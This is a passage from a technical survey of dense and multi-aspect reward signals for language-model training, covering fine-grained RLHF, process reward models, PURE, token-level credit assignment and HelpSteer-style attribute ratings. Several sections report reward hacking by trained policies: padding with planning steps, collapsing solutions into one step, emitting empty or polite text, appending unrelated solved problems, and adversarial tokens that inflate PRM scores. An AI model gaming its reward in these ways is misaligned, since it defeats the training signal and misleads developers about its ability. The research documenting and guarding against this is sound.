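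Human evaluators then compared models trained with fine-grained rewards, with a holistic preference reward and with SFT alone, using 200 test questions. The fine-grained model made the fewest factual errors. The preference model also made far fewer than the SFT model, but unlike the fine-grained model, it produced more irrelevant or repetitive text than the SFT model did. Evaluators judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete than the preference model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The fine-grained model was also more factual and complete than a model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions.

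The difference in overall quality was much smaller. Evaluators rated the fine-grained model better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. That is 61 wins and 49 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit is clearer for the errors that the rewards targeted.

#### Competing rewards

Because each aspect has its own weight, a developer can shift the balance between them. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 99 tokens to 75, and lowering it to 0.2 lengthened the average to 110. The higher weight also reduced the share of sentences that passed the factuality model from 82% to 76%, while the lower weight raised it to 86%. Longer answers contained more text taken from the passages, and such text is rarely wrong.

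Removing one reward model at a time shows the same competition more starkly. The scores below come from the reward models themselves, on the development questions:

| Rewards used in training | Average length (tokens) | Sub-sentences passing relevance | Sentences passing factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
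| Without factuality | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages and approached the 200-token limit. This is unsurprising because every sentence that passes the fact check adds 0.5 to the total reward, so copying another sentence nearly always raises the total when irrelevance isn't penalised. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made up more information.

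#### How accurate the reward models were

The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. The holistic preference model picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wu and colleagues take the last two figures as support for their view that overall quality is a vaguer target than one specific fault. That is plausible, but the two models learned from different kinds of label. The preference pairs were workers' direct choices. The team built the completeness pairs with a text-matching rule that compared the passage sentences each answer drew on with those in the worker's corrected version, and a rule is easier to learn than a person's taste. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper on imperfect rewards,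 gives a further reason for caution, reporting that even improved measures of reward-model quality can correlate only weakly with how well the trained language model performs.

The holistic reward model's 57.2% accuracy also weakens the comparison between the trained models. The InstructGPT reward models reached 69.6% on labelers whose data they weren't trained on, so the holistic reward here may have been unusually poor, and a better one could have closed some of the gap with the fine-grained rewards.

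### Errors without a location

A dense reward has to attach each penalty to some stretch of the answer. This is easy for a false date, but harder when the error comes from missing text or from how individually correct sentences relate to each other.

An omission is the clearest case of an error with no location in the answer. Wu and colleagues' workers judged 75% of the SFT model's answers incomplete, but they could only mark the sentences in the source passages that the answers should have used, so completeness received a single score at the final token. With λ at 0.95, hardly any of that score reaches the start of a long answer directly, so the value model has to learn which openings lead to complete answers.

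Checking facts one at a time can make omissions worse, since a policy can avoid errors by stating fewer facts. Yin and colleagues countered this with a second reward, worth 1 if an answer contained at least as many facts as the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. On a public set of financial questions, the original Qwen3-8B gave 13.4 facts per answer. Training with the faithfulness reward alone reduced this to 12.0, and adding the second reward raised it to 13.5. Smaller omissions persisted, and missing dates that the documents had supplied made up 55% of the remaining errors on the company's own test set. A scorer can locate a missing date more easily than a missing topic, because each financial fact should have a date.

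When two sentences contradict each other, it can be unclear which one to penalise. If a biography gives someone's birth year as 1950 in the first paragraph and puts her twentieth birthday in 1985 in the last, a source may settle which is wrong. Without a source, the error can only be attributed to the two sentences together. For repetition, Wu and colleagues told workers to mark the later passage, which makes sense because the earlier one was fine when the model wrote it. The same convention would penalise the true sentence in the boiling-water answer, where the error comes first. Their reward models had access to the whole answer, so they might detect a conflict between distant sentences, but that wouldn't settle where to put the penalty.

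The scores miss another fault in that answer. The second sentence earns full marks for factuality, but it uses a true fact to support a false conclusion, when the fact supports the opposite one. A text can mislead even when every event in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether automatic checkers detect this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In one of their examples, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

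The test set contains 1,303 cases built from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each true summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model rewrote them as a continuous story. People who checked a sample found that 98% to 100% of the rewritten stories kept the events themselves intact. Performance is measured by AUC-ROC, the chance that a checker scores a true summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50%.

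FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and verifies each one, reached 50.5% with the GPT-4o mini model. The same model reached 64.2%, still a weak result, when it judged the whole text at once. Methods that checked sentence by sentence fell between the two, at 52% to 57%. Smaller units gave worse results here because splitting a text discards the order of its facts, which is what makes it misleading. Zheng and colleagues improved on the fact-by-fact methods by more than 8% by also checking the order of events. These tests of checkers involved no training, but rewarding a policy only for individually true facts would not discourage it from arranging them in a misleading order.

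The best density for a reward depends on the aspect it measures. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score every sentence from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, which makes their signal finer in density, aspect and scale. They treat the first three aspects as properties of individual sentences, whereas completeness generally rises as an answer grows and clarity tends to fall. When they evaluated finished answers, they averaged the sentence scores for the first three, but for completeness and clarity they used only the last sentence's score, which is effectively a holistic score.

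### Small models and short answers

Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 large and T5-large, which each have fewer than a billion parameters, and limited answers to 200 tokens in both experiments. Locating errors should be more useful in longer answers, where a single score covers more text. Longer answers can also contain more contradictions and misleading connections, which sentence-level scores capture poorly.

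Current models also make different mistakes. In the T5 answers, 76% of the error spans that workers marked were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which probably matters less in a stronger model. The factuality model made many of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them. A policy that paraphrases fluently would produce more such sentences, making the factuality reward less reliable. Wu and colleagues did not use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers because they doubted that models trained on T5's errors would work on ChatGPT's.

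Their question-answering experiment also leaves the source of the gain unclear, because the fine-grained model differed from the preference model in how often it gave rewards, in scoring aspects separately, and in the human labels it used. A useful control would have kept the three reward models but given their combined score at the end of the answer. The team did not run one.

Li and colleagues come closer to separating these effects, using a version of DPO that weights each sentence's contribution by its scores. GPT-4 Turbo compared their models' answers with a reference model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct won 25.1% of comparisons before this training and 29.4% after ordinary DPO. Scoring each sentence for helpfulness alone raised the figure to 29.8%, and using all five aspects raised it to 30.3%. The margins of error are about 2 points, too large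 to establish that either density or aspects helped beyond ordinary DPO. The lead over ordinary DPO was wider for a Llama-3-8B model that had been through SFT but no preference training, which went from 3.0% to 3.7% with ordinary DPO and to 6.9% with all five aspects. But Li and colleagues don't report a run of that model with sentence scores for helpfulness alone, so the wider lead can't be divided between density and aspects.

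## Rewards for steps and tokens

Some dense rewards come from a person or a program that judges each step of an answer, which adds information that the overall score doesn't contain. Others come from a formula that divides the overall score among the tokens. This involves no new judgement of the parts, so it can't correct an overall score that missed an error.

One answer in the earlier GRPO example scored 1 despite falsely calling George W. Bush a former governor of Florida. Checking each claim separately would penalise that remark. Redistributing the score could give the remark little or no credit, but the score doesn't indicate that the remark is false.

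Both approaches address credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each part of an answer contributed to the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, defines a step's credit as the difference in expected reward between continuing from the step the model wrote and continuing from a substitute, with everything before the step unchanged. Making this comparison for every token would take far too much computation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and software agents in one test used about 131,000 tokens per task. Practical methods therefore estimate credit, and the model can learn to exploit errors in the estimates during training.

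### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. The cyclist was not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, gaining reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state (here, the prompt and the tokens so far). Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an additional

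F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, which is usually 1 for language models. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.6 after the first step, 0.2 after the second, 0.7 after the third, and 0 again once the answer is complete. The extra rewards are +0.6, −0.4, +0.5 and −0.7, which sum to 0 because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The total reward therefore shifts by the same amount for every complete answer to a prompt, so the best policy doesn't change and padding an answer with more steps gains no extra reward. The sentence-level detoxification reward described earlier relies on the same cancellation.

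Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will be fast or stable. A poor potential can push the policy in the wrong direction for a long time before the cancellation takes effect. Shaping also can't repair a final score that doesn't account for a fault, because it doesn't change the ranking of complete answers.

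A natural potential is the probability that a partly written solution will end in the right answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8 earns a reward of 0.3, and a step that lowers it receives a negative reward. Many step-level methods estimate roughly this probability but reward the probability itself instead of its change, so the intermediate terms no longer cancel when the rewards are summed.

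### Judging each step

A process reward model (PRM) reads the prompt and a solution up to a given step, then scores that step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used school mathematics problems to compare feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but getting the reasoning right required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

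*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) collected human labels on a much larger scale. Annotators marked steps as positive, neutral or negative up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels for solutions to 12,000 problems. When the PRM picked the best of many sampled solutions, it chose a correct one for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final outcomes. The PRM only selected among finished solutions. Training a policy with it is a harder test, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the PRM's scores.

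Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2024) replaced them with labels estimated from sampled completions. From the end of each step, a model completes the solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the known answer becomes the step's label. If six of eight completions succeed after step 3 but only one of eight succeeds after step 4, step 4 probably contains an error. The method needs known answers and many extra samples, and its labels depend on the model that writes the completions. A strong model may recover from a mistake, making a wrong step look right, while a weak one may fail after a correct step.

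*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for known answers. A language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is labelled correct. The votes matched the team's hand labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The team then trained PRMs that write their verdicts as text, including one that explains each verdict before giving it.

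### Dividing one score among tokens

One way to reward tokens when no one has judged the parts of an answer is to divide the reward model's score according to its attention weights. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan et al., 2024) uses the weights that set how much each token feeds into the computation at the final position, where the model produces the score. A token with 5% of the attention receives about 5% of the score. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. But attention may not reflect which tokens caused the score, as *S2T-RLHF* points out.

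Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, measure a part's contribution by comparing scores with and without it. For example, a reward model might give 0 to an empty answer, 0.2 to sentence A alone, 0.4 to sentence B alone and 1.0 to both. Adding A contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if B is already there, for an average of 0.4. Adding B contributes 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if A is already there, for an average of 0.6. The two averages add up to the full score of 1.0. An answer with twenty sentences has about a million subsets to score, so longer answers require approximations.

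*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) proposes SCAR, a method based on Shapley values, as an alternative to scoring unfinished answers. Reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for answers that stop halfway can be wrong. Shapley methods probably don't avoid this problem entirely, because an answer with sentences missing from the middle is also an unusual input.

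DPO's formula for an answer's reward, β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, also yields rewards for tokens. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

β · log( π_DPO(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = Σₜ β · log( π_DPO(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO; Zhong et al., 2024) trains a new policy with PPO, using β times the log of the ratio between a token's probabilities after and before DPO as that token's reward. A token whose probability tripled receives 1.10β, and one whose probability halved receives −0.69β. Unlike shares of a single reward divided according to attention, these rewards can be positive for some tokens and negative for others in the same answer. But they still come from comparisons between whole answers, so a faulty phrase that often appears in preferred answers can receive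 a positive reward.

PRIME, from Cui and colleagues (2025), uses the same decomposition for problems with checkable results. A second language model learns from right-or-wrong labels for complete solutions, and its probability ratios supply an implicit process reward for each token. PRIME keeps training this model on the policy's latest solutions, so the rewards can adapt as the policy changes. It's unclear how much these token rewards add to an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Rahman and colleagues list an average of 43.6% for PRIME across six mathematics benchmarks and 43.9% for their own model trained on final answers alone, though the two models had different training recipes.

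#### Sentences before tokens

*S2T-RLHF* rests on the argument that people judge answers by their sentences, so a preference score contains too little information to credit individual words reliably. The method first estimates how much each sentence matters. It creates up to three altered versions of the sentence, each with one word deleted, and records how the reward model's score for the whole answer changes. A formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a gain fairly, converts these changes into sentence shares. It is meant to keep one striking sentence from taking most of the credit. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In PPO, the shares scale the answer's advantage A:

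Aₜ = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(wₜ / w̄) ]

The weight wₜ is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, and λ sets how much the shares matter. The clipping keeps any one token from dominating.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge preferred the method's answers in 53% of comparisons with standard training, and the standard answers in 36.5%. Against SCAR, the split was 48% to 43%. In tests with high learning rates, a version that weighted only tokens became unstable early in training more often than one that weighted only sentences, which supports the argument about noise. But the judge preferred the full method to the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, and to the token-only version by 49% to 42%. Token weights seem to improve the final answers even though they make training less stable.

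#### Weighting tokens by their predicted effect

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradients to estimate how GRPO's planned increase or decrease in each token's probability would affect the score. Tokens whose planned change should raise the score the most get larger weights, up to a limit of 4, while the average weight within an answer stays at 1.

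When training started from Qwen3-14B-Base after light SFT, the method won 50% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, while ordinary GRPO won 37%. Shuffling the same weights among an answer's tokens reduced the win rate to 33%, so the gain depended on which tokens received the large weights. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, the win rate improved only from 72.8% to 73.7%, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

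The same experiment included RED, an older redistribution method that scores the partial answer after each token and credits that token with the change in score. These changes add up to the final score, as in potential-based shaping, yet the win rate was only 13%. Inaccurate scores for unfinished answers are a likely cause, because the policy learns from them even if the errors cancel out in the total.

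*S2T-RLHF* and the method of Hu and colleagues never use negative weights, so every token keeps the sign of the whole answer's advantage. If the Bush answer scores above average, training still makes the remark about Florida more probable, though perhaps by less than it does the name. The shaping theorem doesn't apply to either method, because they rescale the advantage instead of adding rewards that cancel.

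### PURE and the worst step

PRMs do identify errors that a final score misses, but they have often failed as training rewards. DeepSeek, for example, listed them among its unsuccessful attempts when it developed R1. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the trouble to the standard practice of adding up step scores. With no discount, the return of step t, which is the total reward credited to it, is:

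G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)

Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, where the third step contains an error. The total is 1.8. If the policy adds two harmless opening remarks that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 3.6, although the error remains and the final answer is still wrong. This happens because each good step adds to the total and nothing later cancels the gain, which is also why the cyclist rode in circles.

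When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule to training in a method called PURE. If w is the worst step, the return becomes:

G(t) = min( r(t), …, r(n) ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they no longer affect the minimum score.

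PURE achieves this by transforming the step scores and leaving the rest of the training code unchanged:

r*(i) = r(i) · exp(−r(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−r(j)/T)

The fraction is a softmax, which produces weights that sum to 1. Lower scores get higher weights, and as the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight. The algorithm then adds up the transformed scores as usual. With the temperature of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used in training, the example gives:

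| Step | PRM score | Return from summing | Transformed score | PURE return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 2, correct | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 3, wrong | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4, consistent with step 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When rewards are summed, even the wrong step has a positive return because of the step after it. Training subtracts a baseline before using these returns, but the opening steps still have the highest values. Under PURE, the two extra remarks would change nothing because the minimum would still be −0.6.

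In one problem from the team's training runs, the model had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three steps about how to approach the problem, then six steps of calculation that included several errors. Summing gave the three planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps negative returns. Training on such returns makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. With the softmax transform, all nine returns were negative, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

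#### Results with and without known answers

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many steps as runs with final-answer rewards to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark.

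The team also tried adding a small number of verifiable rewards. They kept the known answers for a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and gave an extra reward of 1 for a correct final answer on those. The table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before RL | Final answers only, all problems | PRM only | PRM plus 10% of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
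| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(Cheng and colleagues state 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM only, but their five benchmark scores average 48.3%.)

The combination performed best for all three models while using a tenth of the known answers. The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the combination's average lead over final-answer rewards is 0.6 points. The leads for the other two models are spread more evenly. All these figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

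#### Three kinds of hacking

The experiments produced three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause.

1. **Planning without solving.** This followed from summing, as in the rotation problem. The policy learned to write the kind of step that scored well and to leave out the calculation.
2. **One enormous step.** This appeared when the team subtracted a baseline at every step. If the baseline is 0.1 per step, a solution with a total score of 0.5 keeps 0.4 when written as one step but falls to −0.5 when written as ten. The policy learned to put everything into a single step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to check. A baseline computed over tokens fixed this.
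3. **No solution at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing whether anything follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error.

The worst-step rule doesn't prevent the last of these and may even encourage it. An added step can lower the minimum score but can't raise it, so a policy can avoid a low score by claiming very little. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed in this way. For the larger mathematics model, this happened around training step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Training remained stable when 10% of the problems also had a reward based on the final answer, since an empty answer never earns that reward.

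Final-answer rewards also have a weakness. In one run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that happened to end correctly, and the verifier accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. The team then gave such solutions a reward of 0, but this helped little because the policy produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

### Attacks on process reward models

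Cheng and colleagues found these failures while trying to make training work. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for failures in three publicly available PRMs: two sizes of Skywork's model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The PRMs' scores run from 0 to 1.

They first edited solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rephrasing a solution without changing its mathematics lowered the average score by 0.02 or less, as it should. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered it by 0.78 for the Qwen PRM but only 0.15 for the 7B Skywork PRM. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered it by 0.32 and 0.20, respectively, so a policy could keep much of its reward while solving the wrong problem.

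Next, the team used the PRMs' gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 such tokens to new solutions raised their average score from the 1.5B-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack raised the average from the 7B Skywork model only from 0.32 to 0.38, and slightly lowered the score from the Qwen PRM. These results show a severe problem in only one of the three models, although the paper's summary presents it as a general weakness. Each test used only eight solutions.

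Ordinary RL did more damage than the targeted search. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen PRM's reward was the score of the worst step, so this is the same failure as Cheng and colleagues' third kind of hacking.

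To find out what the small Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since accuracy hardly rose during training.

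The conditions were unusually hard because the reward didn't depend on the final answer and AIME problems are far beyond a policy of this size, which left few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows what behavior a PRM allows when nothing else constrains the policy, but it doesn't show that PRMs fail whenever developers use them in training.

### The same step verdicts, used four ways

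To learn whether density itself helps, researchers need to keep the judge the same and vary only how training uses its verdicts. Rahman and colleagues came close to this with the PRM that explains its verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using four reward formulas:

| Reward | How training uses the verdicts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 1 if the PRM judges the whole solution correct, otherwise 0 | 41.1% |
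| Step average | 0.6 × final verdict + 0.4 × share of steps judged correct | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | The final verdict's advantage, set to 0 for steps whose verdict disagrees with it | 44.0% |
| Global step reward | 80% final-verdict advantage, 20% advantage from step scores | 41.2% |

The average covers MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. A run rewarded for matching the known final answer reached 38%. Although the final verdict is a holistic reward, it worked better than matching known answers and about as well as the global step reward. Much of its effectiveness seems to come from the PRM's written reasoning. On a wider set of six benchmarks, a PRM that wrote explanations led to 47.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for a PRM that gave only verdicts and 43.9% for known answers.

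The step average did worst because the policy could raise it by adding steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions split into several parts. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. GRPO can turn this small gain into a strong incentive because, when every solution in a group gets the same final verdict, only the step average differs, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny differences.

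The global step reward had the opposite problem because it divides each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution receives 0.1, while a solution written as one step can receive 1. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy wrote its solutions as a single step. In PURE, a badly chosen baseline had the same effect.

Holistic rewards could also be exploited. At first, the policy could keep writing after its answer, and it learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended solution, so rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer and no text after it. The weak response to mismatched questions that Tiwari and colleagues measured is the kind of flaw that makes such an exploit possible.

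The selective advantage gained about 3 points over the final verdict, which is the best evidence here that locating errors helps. It avoids penalising the correct steps of a failed solution or rewarding the wrong steps of a successful one. It never adds reward for a step, so splitting a step in two does not directly increase the reward. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions still grew longer. The PRM found few errors in very long solutions, and when it marked nearly every step correct, its step verdicts no longer filtered out much.

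Dense rewards therefore help when the judge can recognise an error within a step and the policy can't raise its reward by changing the number of steps. Such errors are unusually easy to recognise in mathematics, the only domain Rahman and colleagues tested. Before training, developers can check whether changing the number of steps raises the reward. They can take a scored solution, split one step, merge all the steps or delete everything after the first sentence, and then score it again.

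## Reward models that score several qualities

A step in a mathematics problem is usually right or wrong, but an answer to a medical question can be accurate but confusing, or clear but missing a warning, so developers often want a separate score for each quality. Separate scores only help if each one measures its own quality. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression influences every score. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, educators adopted marking schemes with separate criteria partly to counter this bias. A reward model with a strong halo effect would give an answer high marks for accuracy because it was well written, so its separate scores would provide little more information than a single score.

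Developers use four main designs:

| Design | Labels | What training learns | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings | A rating for each attribute of each answer | To predict every rating | The level of each attribute |
| Comparisons plus ratings | Preferred answers and attribute ratings | One internal representation that serves both | An overall score and attribute levels |
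| Fixed rules | Whether or how well an answer follows each rule | How much each rule counts, or to predict the rule scores | Which rules an answer breaks |
| Rubric for each prompt | A list of criteria for that prompt | Often nothing, because an existing model checks the criteria | Which criteria an answer meets |

### Ratings for fixed attributes

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-known public source of attribute ratings. The original, *HelpSteer* (2023), contains 37,120 samples that about 200 annotators rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept these attributes in *HelpSteer2*, rating each from 0 to 4, but had at least three people rate every answer. After filtering out about half of the annotations, they had ratings for 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

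Their reward model ends in a layer that outputs five numbers, and training minimises the squared error:

loss = Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ − human ratingₖ)²

A predicted rating has a fixed meaning. A helpfulness score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt, so a developer can discard every SFT example that scores below 3. Bradley-Terry scores don't allow this because they are only comparable between answers to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a single benchmark.

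RL still needs one number per answer. The HelpSteer2 team used:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

An answer rated 3, 2 and 4 on these attributes scores 5.35 out of a possible 7.6. The team chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Because the weights were tuned on RewardBench, the reward model's accuracy on it is less reliable as evidence.

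ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, replaces fixed weights with a gate, a small network that sets the weight of each rating according to the prompt. The gate could give more weight to correctness for a question about drug doses and to coherence for a short story. It is trained on comparisons between answers. A developer can see which ratings counted for a given prompt but can't easily tell why.

#### Are the five attributes distinct?

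The HelpSteer2 ratings allow a first check. The table shows agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

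Verbosity is clearly a separate quality, since annotators agree on it moderately well and it is almost unrelated to helpfulness. Correctness is very strongly correlated with helpfulness. This could be a halo effect, or people may find wrong answers unhelpful. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. The correlation was lower, at 0.85, in the original HelpSteer, whose answers came from a weaker model. They suggest that factual errors now decide how helpful an answer is because nearly all answers are coherent.

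The correlation could reflect a real link between the qualities or a halo effect. Having different people rate each attribute would be a better test, because one person's general impression couldn't then affect both scores. If the correlation dropped by more than ordinary disagreement between raters could explain, much of it came from the halo effect. To test the reward model, a developer could make one date wrong in a good answer and compare the scores before and after. Correctness should fall, helpfulness may fall too, and coherence should stay the same.

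The combined reward comes close to a single quality score. In the human ratings, the helpfulness and correctness terms together have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with only 0.3 for the coherence term. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight.

Scoring extra attributes added little in a direct test. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 70B, one on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and the other on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute model scored 92.4% on RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for the helpfulness model, which didn't need weights to combine several scores. The five-attribute model did better only in the category with the closest pairs of chat answers, by 85.5% to 84.2%. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better answer overall, so it doesn't measure how well a model scores verbosity.

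Giving correctness its own weight in the reward didn't guarantee a more truthful policy. In HelpSteer2, a model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56 after PPO training on the weighted reward. HelpSteer2 suggests that the training prompts may have contained too few multiple-choice questions. DPO on pairs chosen by helpfulness alone raised the score to 0.63.

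Some evaluations of multi-aspect rewards can't detect a halo effect. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then weighted the scores equally as the reward for GRPO. All four scores rose, and the smallest policy's safety score went from 0.42 to 0.70. But the same reward model produced the final scores, so all four would also have risen if it had learned only one general impression.

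### Aspects recovered from written feedback

NVIDIA's next datasets dropped the attribute ratings. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed set of attributes may be too coarse, since a low mark for correctness doesn't show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. Their 7,000 annotators instead wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer, beginning with one overall level from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, each with a strength from "slightly better" to "much better" and a short justification.

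*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted separate aspects of quality from written feedback. A language model read each comment and listed yes-or-no principles, such as "code readability: no", quoting the words that supported each one. The team removed principles marked "partially" and kept the rest only if other annotators' comments on the same answer contained a close match. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, of which 1,414 were distinct. Three people checked 126 samples, and their majority view matched the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

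The reward model receives a prompt, an answer and one principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies it:

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 1.39. At 0.5 each, it is 0.

To test whether the model follows the principle, the team built PrincipleBench. It contains 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one answer satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. The table compares their model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data, which gives one overall score and never sees the principle:

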